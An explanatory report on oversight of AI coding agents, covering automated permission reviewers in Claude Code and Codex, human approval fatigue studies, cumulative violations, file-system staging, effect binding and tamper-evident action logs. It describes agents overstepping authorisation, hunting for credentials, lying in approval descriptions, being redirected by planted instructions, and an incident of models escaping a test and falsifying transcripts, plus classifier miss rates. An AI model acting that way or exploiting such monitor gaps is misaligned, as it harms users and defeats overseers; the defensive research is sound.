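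Shorter lists reduce this risk, and each list can be based on the agent's role. In Maiti's design, research agents can reach their model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider and two messaging services. Maiti notes that a list of network addresses goes out of date when large websites change theirs, and that developers sometimes need temporary access to a new site while they build something.

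## Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer

Network limits don't stop a harmful request to a site the agent needs for its work. An approval gate can hold such a request until someone reviews it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval for almost everything it did. Users approved nearly every request, and during 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to a second language model.

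### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A long task could therefore produce dozens of prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

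A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would approve those 97. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but they also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

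Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python, and a Python script can do almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed all commands beginning with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

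These shortcuts can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than trust. Some users, however, replace prompts with another kind of supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

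### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for most interactive sessions. Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and it may exist on Ana's machine, a server she shares with colleagues, or both. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of the checks.

1. Claude Code compares each tool call with rules that Ana or her company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule prompts Ana, and an "allow" rule usually lets the call run. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to admit any code, such as the ones for Python.
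2. If no rule applies, calls that only read information go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder. Claude can list the branches at this step. Ana can inspect the edits later through version control.
3. Most other calls go to the classifier, a separate language model. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs.
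4. If the first stage flags the call, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it answers. The call is refused only if this second stage flags it too.
5. After a refusal, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Here it might delete only the branches on Ana's machine, or ask her which ones she meant.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. An unattended run may have nobody to prompt, so in March Claude Code ended such runs at the limit. It now refuses the action and lets Claude keep working, which saves the rest of the task but gives a misguided agent more attempts.

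The classifier's instructions distinguish actions the user authorised from actions that only serve the user's goal. Ana's request doesn't authorise deleting branches from the shared server. One of Anthropic's own agents once deleted branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction. The default rules also block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error. The agent at PocketOS, which ran in Cursor, did much the same thing.

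The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something. It also does not receive tool results, which could contain planted instructions. If a web page contains instructions to send a password file to a stranger, the classifier never receives the page, but it can still compare the attempted upload with what Ana asked for. A separate filter scans tool results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

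This means that if Claude cancels "job abc123" and Ana never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the ID in a list of her jobs or made it up. Anthropic tried including the missing material, but the classifier then did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

A sub-agent receives its task from the main agent, but inside the sub-agent the task looks like a user's request, even if no user asked for it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts and reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the sub-agent returns its work.

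### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's March tests measured two kinds of error: blocking harmless actions and allowing dangerous ones.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

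The second stage can only cancel the first stage's blocks, so it reduces wrongful blocks but also lets through more actions that should be blocked. By these figures, it cancelled about 95% of the wrongful blocks and about 11% of the correct blocks of overeager actions. For every 10,000 harmless calls, it reduced wrongful blocks from 850 to 40.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what users would do otherwise. Claude usually has to retry once after each wrongful block, which is tolerable 40 times but much less so 850 times. Users who tire of a cautious reviewer can switch to the mode that skips the checks, and then the first stage's lower miss rate doesn't help them.

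The 17% figure is also uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In August it published a study of how carefully people review actions.

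### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

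People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that people approved and allowed only six that people stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for the classifier's misses.

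People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Hasty testers may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the planted command's position.

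Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The human testers probably scored lower than they would have on their own systems, because they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised their score, though. The task may also have been easy for the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command inserted into unrelated work is easier to recognise than an overeager action that looks like a sensible next step.

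The announcement also doesn't give a rate of wrongful blocks for the study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March makes it unlikely that the classifier refused nearly everything, although Anthropic has changed it since.

These objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they are good reasons not to assume that people always perform at 13.6%. Yan (2026) got a very different figure in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

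Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas a Claude Code user may read 50 technical commands before reaching one that matters. The two studies also measured different things, since whether someone rejects a lounge pass depends on their preferences as well as the agent's authority. Together, the studies suggest that human review depends heavily on how many prompts people see and how easily they can understand them.

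Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In the first, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. In the second, participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

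### Flagged sessions in production

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 was equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

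These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if both modes produce the same number of seriously harmful sessions. For example, if each mode produced 24 such sessions, all of them flagged, and the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or how many it examined.

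Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions, regardless of which reviewer was better. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the tester study, in which a person and the classifier judged the same commands.

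### When the request leaves its limits unstated

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate on harder cases. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

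Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions (54%) that went outside the permitted scope. Qwen Code's reviewer approved 80% and Codex's 93%. All three also blocked some authorised actions, and the difference in blocking rates between permitted and forbidden actions was not statistically significant. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier twice more, it approved 10 the first time and 16 the second.

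Most of these errors are weak evidence of how well a reviewer can spot danger. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, such as one limiting the agent's deletions to development files that belonged to Alex and to one component, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

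| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits also helped the agents. When they restarted the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A more powerful reviewer model was not a reliable substitute for stating the limits. Codex's stronger reviewer approved 82 of the 84 actions it should have blocked.

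The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried user's instructions may not be. Still, the experiment shows that a person can provide information a classifier can't. Ana knows whose files she meant, even if she didn't say so. Asking her is useful if the prompt shows who owns the files, but she may not need to be asked if she states the limit at the start.

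Some errors remained after that because the reviewer could not identify the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result that Claude Code's classifier never receives. Yang and colleagues had several models judge the same actions under a common test procedure. With the limits stated, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The researchers did not test tool results containing planted instructions, and Anthropic removed tool results from the classifier's input to avoid that danger.

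### Codex's Auto-review and deliberate attacks

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex needs no approval for actions that stay inside its sandbox. When it requests access outside the sandbox, for instance to a blocked website, a second agent reviews the request. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user without the reviewer. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

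| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
| Does it receive tool results? | No | Yes, in a shortened transcript |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews |
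| At the limit | Prompts the user again | Ends the agent's current turn |

Codex relies heavily on its sandbox, which limits what an unreviewed action can reach. But a command that destroys files the agent is allowed to edit stays inside the sandbox, so Auto-review doesn't examine it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. Anthropic's test used real actions, so comparing that figure with the 83% caught in March doesn't show which product is better.

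In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode accounts for little of that difference, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even with permission checks off. Auto-review had a larger effect, since 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

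The classifier is easier to defeat when an attacker studies it. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and its surroundings, it missed 7%. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

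### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because the classifier misses some dangerous actions. The 11% miss rate in the tester study may be acceptable for a test server that someone can rebuild in an hour, but it is too high for the only copy of a customer database. Reading a proposed deletion takes a few minutes at most, which is little effort compared with the loss it could prevent.

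Claude Code users can reserve such decisions for a person. An "ask" rule for deployment commands still triggers a prompt in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks them in every mode. A user can also type "don't push", which the classifier treats as a prohibition. But Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

The classifier blocks many destructive actions by default, including production deployments, and Ana can clear some of these blocks only by naming the action and its target. For example, if she writes "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history on the server), she must also name the branch. This takes more thought than clicking a button and leaves a clearer record of what she approved. But a second person might notice a mistake Ana has made, as in DevOps peer review.

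Removing routine prompts should leave people more attention for the important ones, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests they look harder at larger decisions. But Yan's participants were no better at blocking excessive actions when a model had removed nearly half the prompts. People may also follow an agent's lead on large decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

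## What a reviewer needs to see before approving an action

Even when an automated reviewer handles routine requests, a person still has to judge some of the others. Most approval prompts show only the agent's next action, but the reason to refuse it may be something the agent did several steps earlier.

### When each step is permitted but the sequence is not

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only."

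1. The agent reads the invoices, as the task requires.
2. It reads a vendor's note that contains a planted instruction, and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent is allowed to create files.
3. It asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The email tool is permitted, and the auditor is an approved recipient.

The approval prompt for step 3 shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. To see the problem, the reviewer has to remember the user's restriction and know where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of problem a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

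### Four screens for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested what helps reviewers notice such problems by recruiting 80 volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps.

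The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of approving. It showed the user's restriction at the top in the original wording, then the file's history and the pending action. Just above the buttons, reviewers could read that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor, and they could open the events that supported this statement. The ledger did not label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

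The ledger beat the conventional prompt, but its extra facts could explain that result. It also beat the log, which contains the same facts, so that comparison isolates the effect of how the facts are organised.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
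| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Nearly three quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals came between the conventional prompt and the log, which gave reviewers more information. The further drop with the ledger was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but it might be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that the ledger saved time is slightly better, since the interval for the time difference just excludes zero. The ledger also changed several parts of the screen at once, so the experiment can't show whether the consequence statement or something else in the layout made the difference.

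Reviewers with the ledger still approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with the ledger and reviewers with the log each approved seven of 30. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram of the file's history might work better.

The results may also be too optimistic for everyday use, because half the requests in the experiment were violations and approval fatigue is a greater risk when violations are rare.

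### Where the consequence statement comes from

The volunteers always saw correct statements. In a working system, a monitor has to produce them from a record of the agent's tool calls and their effects, without relying on the agent's own account. It tracks the lineage of each file, meaning the sources that went into it. If the agent makes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the lineage *L* of the new file includes everything in theirs:

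*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

`report.csv` therefore counts as derived from the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent names it. Lineage alone does not show whether the action is allowed, because a file of totals also derives from those rows. The monitor must also check how the agent made the file and compare the result with the user's restriction. It then classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete.

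The monitor detected 107 of 120 test violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. Hossain and colleagues also used it as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. With one small model as the agent, the gate cut runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to six out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the researchers removed part of the event record, the monitor detected only 64% of cumulative violations, and the gate let the agent finish only 77% of legitimate tasks.

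The gate runs without human attention, so it is a sensible first check when the record is complete. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of the missing evidence. They also warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, though their experiment did not test this.

### A command can hide its effect

A reviewer may see the exact command a coding agent wants to run and still not know what it will do. Approval prompts that didn't make a command's effects clear contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which cover 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports show how damage happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people mostly report things that go wrong.

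Approving a routine-looking prompt to run a Python setup script permits whatever code is inside the script. A command to build a program may also run code from a package that someone else wrote, and that code could read the user's login keys. Conversely, many different commands can delete the same file, so blocking one does not protect the file.

Remembered approvals make this worse because they also cover later actions the reviewer hasn't seen. In one example, Codex asked to replace a word in a single file and offered to stop asking about that kind of editing command. Accepting the offer would have allowed similar edits to any file the agent could reach.

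The researchers propose moving the controls into the file system, the part of the operating system that reads and writes files. Every program has to go through the file system to change a file, whatever command started it. They built a version called YoloFS, which has three mechanisms.

- **Staging** holds the agent's changes apart from the real files. The agent can continue as if the changes had taken effect, but they become permanent only when the user reviews and commits them.
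- **Snapshots** record the state after each command. The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier snapshot.
- **Progressive permission** pauses access to sensitive locations and asks the user. The prompt names the file and the operation, and the user can make the answer apply to that file whichever command tries to open it. This matters most for secrets, because nobody can undo a leak by restoring a file.

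The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks, while with YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they remained staged for the user to reject. In one of these, a deployment script had deleted the source code. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with almost the same success rate.

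These results support showing effects to the agent, but the study did not test whether people would catch the remaining damage in a final review. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so their lists of changes were short. YoloFS controls only files, so it would not have held back the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent sent a request to another company's server.

### Approving exactly what runs

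An accurate prompt does little good if the agent can change the action after the user approves it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval applies to exactly the action that runs. The second condition is called effect binding. European payment rules similarly tie the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes.

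The Agent Step-Up system uses a gateway on a machine the agent cannot control. It would handle a refund that needs approval as follows.

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call to refund $60 on order 1182.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, Δ, and computes a fingerprint, *h* = *H*(Δ). The function *H* gives a different fingerprint if any argument changes.
3. The gateway creates an approval card from Δ and displays it on the user's phone. The agent's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
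4. If the user approves, the phone signs data that includes the fingerprint.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent has since changed the order number or the amount, the fingerprints do not match and nothing runs.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks for building agents. They could measure whether an approval was tied to the approved action in eight of them, and in four of those, someone or something with access to the paused task could change what ran after approval. In their scripted tests, attacks that changed an approved action or reused an old approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

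Binding does not help if the user approves a misleading description. In one example, the agent adds a hidden second recipient to an email and omits it from its description. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models on attacks like this. The models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

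These tests used simulated approvers, not people. When the agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 3% of the time if the approver compared the card with the task, but 54% of the time if the approver trusted the agent's explanation on the card. Removing the explanation reduced the 54% to 5%. These results support leaving the agent's explanation off the card, much as Anthropic withholds such explanations from Claude Code's automated reviewer.

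Effect binding would not solve the invoice problem by itself. The card would correctly show that the agent is asking to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and the gateway would send exactly that file, but the reviewer would still need to see the file's history.

### Limits on the total

An approval threshold can miss a harmful sequence even when each action is what it appears to be. If the shop requires approval for any refund over $50, an agent can issue five refunds of $40, a total of $200, without approval. The Progent policy for order 1182 has the same weakness.

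An aggregate limit counts actions together. By default, Agent Step-Up requires fresh approval when a user's agents exceed five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. The user's earlier permission for similar actions is not enough. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, split payments succeeded every time without an aggregate limit and never with one.

The tests used a scripted attack that the limit was designed to stop, so they show that the mechanism works but not that $200 in ten minutes is the right setting. An agent that stayed just within the limit could still spend about $1,200 an hour. An operator would probably need a daily limit as well, but each added limit makes it more likely that legitimate work will have to wait for approval.

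Agent Step-Up limits how many approvals an agent can request and locks it out after three denials, but an agent that kept asking still got approval in 45 to 60% of trials with a simulated inattentive person.

### Standing rules

A user can also set rules in advance for whole classes of actions. These rules should reduce the number of prompts, but they protect the user only if they determine what happens without another prompt. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules for broad categories mostly chose "ask". They blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, fewer than participants who decided on each action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

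The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time overall once the time spent writing them was included. The participants felt as much in control as the other groups, so a feeling of control is poor evidence of protection.

Broad categories explain part of the result. A rule against spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass nobody had asked for. But every action involving private data was excessive, so "never" would have been the best rule there, yet only ten of 35 participants chose it. The participants had to write the rules before they knew which cases would come up. The experiment doesn't explain why they approved so many of the actions they were later asked about.

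Conleash lets users set narrower rules than "always allow" while the agent is working. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to search a sales folder for prices. An ordinary "always allow" button would let the search tool look anywhere on the computer from then on. With Conleash, the user can limit the approval to that file or folder, for example. Conleash describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. A later call runs automatically only if it stays within a boundary the user has approved for all four. If the agent tries to search the user's home folder, Conleash asks again.

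Users can also write rules that no later approval can override, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Conleash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so compressing a file before sending it does not get around the rule.

In a study, 16 participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred Conleash. It enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, and the three failures involved vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos."

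Participants may have been more willing to commit to a rule because they were responding to a concrete request and could limit the rule to similar cases. But Li and colleagues mainly measured which buttons people chose and which interface they liked, and did not show that people using Conleash approved fewer harmful actions. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. A narrow rule limits the damage from that habit, but someone in a hurry can still choose the broadest option.

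Software could also suggest rules based on a user's past approvals, but that is risky if the approvals were careless. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, about a third of practitioners who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. The study also recommends distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. Someone who stops an agent from deleting a file may want it to choose a different file or to stop deleting files altogether.

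### Approving a plan

A plan lets the reviewer judge the approach before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, according to Anthropic.

The agent might not follow the plan, though. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap." In one common design, a planner writes a plan and passes it to another component that isn't required to follow it. Approving such a plan does little to restrict what the agent does. An enforcement point could make the approval binding by turning the approved steps into rules and requiring new approval for anything outside them.

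The reviewer can also check the work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, given how long people take to find an error, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Such checkpoints can catch errors before they spread, but one placed to save time may come too late to stop an irreversible payment.

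| What the person approves | What the reviewer can judge | Main weakness | What makes it more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | The exact step about to run | Relevant history may be missing, and frequent prompts cause fatigue | Relevant history on the screen, and effect binding |
| A plan | The overall approach | The agent may depart from it | Enforcement of the approved steps |
| A standing rule | A class of future actions | The rule may be too broad, or leave the decision for later | Narrow boundaries and firm prohibitions |

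Products often combine these approaches. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems and found approval of individual actions in 15, configurable access limits in 16 and written policies in 14. They judged that no approach combined strong protection with little effort from the user.

In the invoice example, the user might approve a sensible plan to calculate totals and email them, because the agent has not yet read the vendor's note. A standing rule against sending raw invoice rows outside the company could block the email without asking anyone, but only if the system has identified `report.csv` as containing those rows. A person reviewing the email also needs to know that the file contains them.

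## Agent Flight Recorder makes changes to an action log detectable

A system needs a record of the agent's earlier steps to show a reviewer where `report.csv` came from. Investigators need the same record after an incident, when somebody may have a reason to change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Outside investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

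*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype log that makes changes to the record of an agent's actions detectable. The log adapts decades-old cryptographic methods to agents' actions.

### What an entry should contain

For the refund on order 1182, a useful entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The customer, identified by login |
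| Which agent acted | Support agent, version 2.4 |
| Call the model proposed | Refund, order 1182, $40 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 7 of the refund policy |
| Approval | Not required |
| Call that ran | Refund, order 1182, $40 |
| Result | Payment company confirmed the refund |
| Time | 14:02:15 |

Flight Recorder stores the proposed call and the executed call separately, so an investigator can see whether the call changed before it ran. It also records which sources the agent had read, which software versions were running, and whether the action ran in staging or production. If another agent delegated the task, the entry points to the matching entry in that agent's log. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and may contain private information.

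A tool call's arguments matter as much as the tool's name. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the draft internet standard AIMS lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that an agent sent an email, but not whether it went to the auditor or to a newspaper.

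An approval field is only as reliable as its source. Zhao constructed a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend storing a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, much as Agent Step-Up does.

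### How a hash chain exposes a change

The fingerprints that link the entries of a tamper-evident log are hashes. The usual hash function for logs, SHA-256, turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Since *h*ᵢ₋₁ depends on all the earlier entries, *h*ᵢ depends on the whole history up to and including entry *i*.

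A toy hash function can show the effect. It starts from 0, and for each refund it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the refund amount and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the shop's agent makes three refunds, and someone later changes the second from $60 to $40 to hide that it exceeded the shop's $50 limit.

| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Correct hash after the change |
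|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $60 | 80 | $40 | 60 |
| 3 | $30 | 70 | $30 | 10 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 3 × 40 + 40 = 160, which leaves 60, but the log contains 80. If the culprit replaces the 80 with 60, the third hash should be 10, but the log contains 70. If the culprit also replaces the 70 with 10, all the hashes match again.

An administrator who can write to the whole log can therefore change entries and recalculate the hashes without being detected. The calculation needs no secret, and a program can redo millions of hashes quickly. Keeping a copy of the latest hash where the administrator cannot change it makes such changes detectable. An auditor who has a copy of the original hash, 70, can tell that a log ending in 10 has been altered. That one short hash lets the auditor detect changes to any entry up to that point, but not to later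 entries.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, records each authorization decision as an entry in this kind of chain. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether an entry is missing or altered. The gateway can also provide its latest hash for storage elsewhere, and Kodathala warns that only such an outside copy can expose a rewrite of the entire log.

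Signatures do not solve this problem if the suspect holds the signing key. In aiAuthZ, each user shares a key with the gateway, so the gateway could in principle forge a user's signature. The operator can therefore use the signed messages to confirm that a request was genuine, but they are not proof to an outsider who distrusts the operator.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

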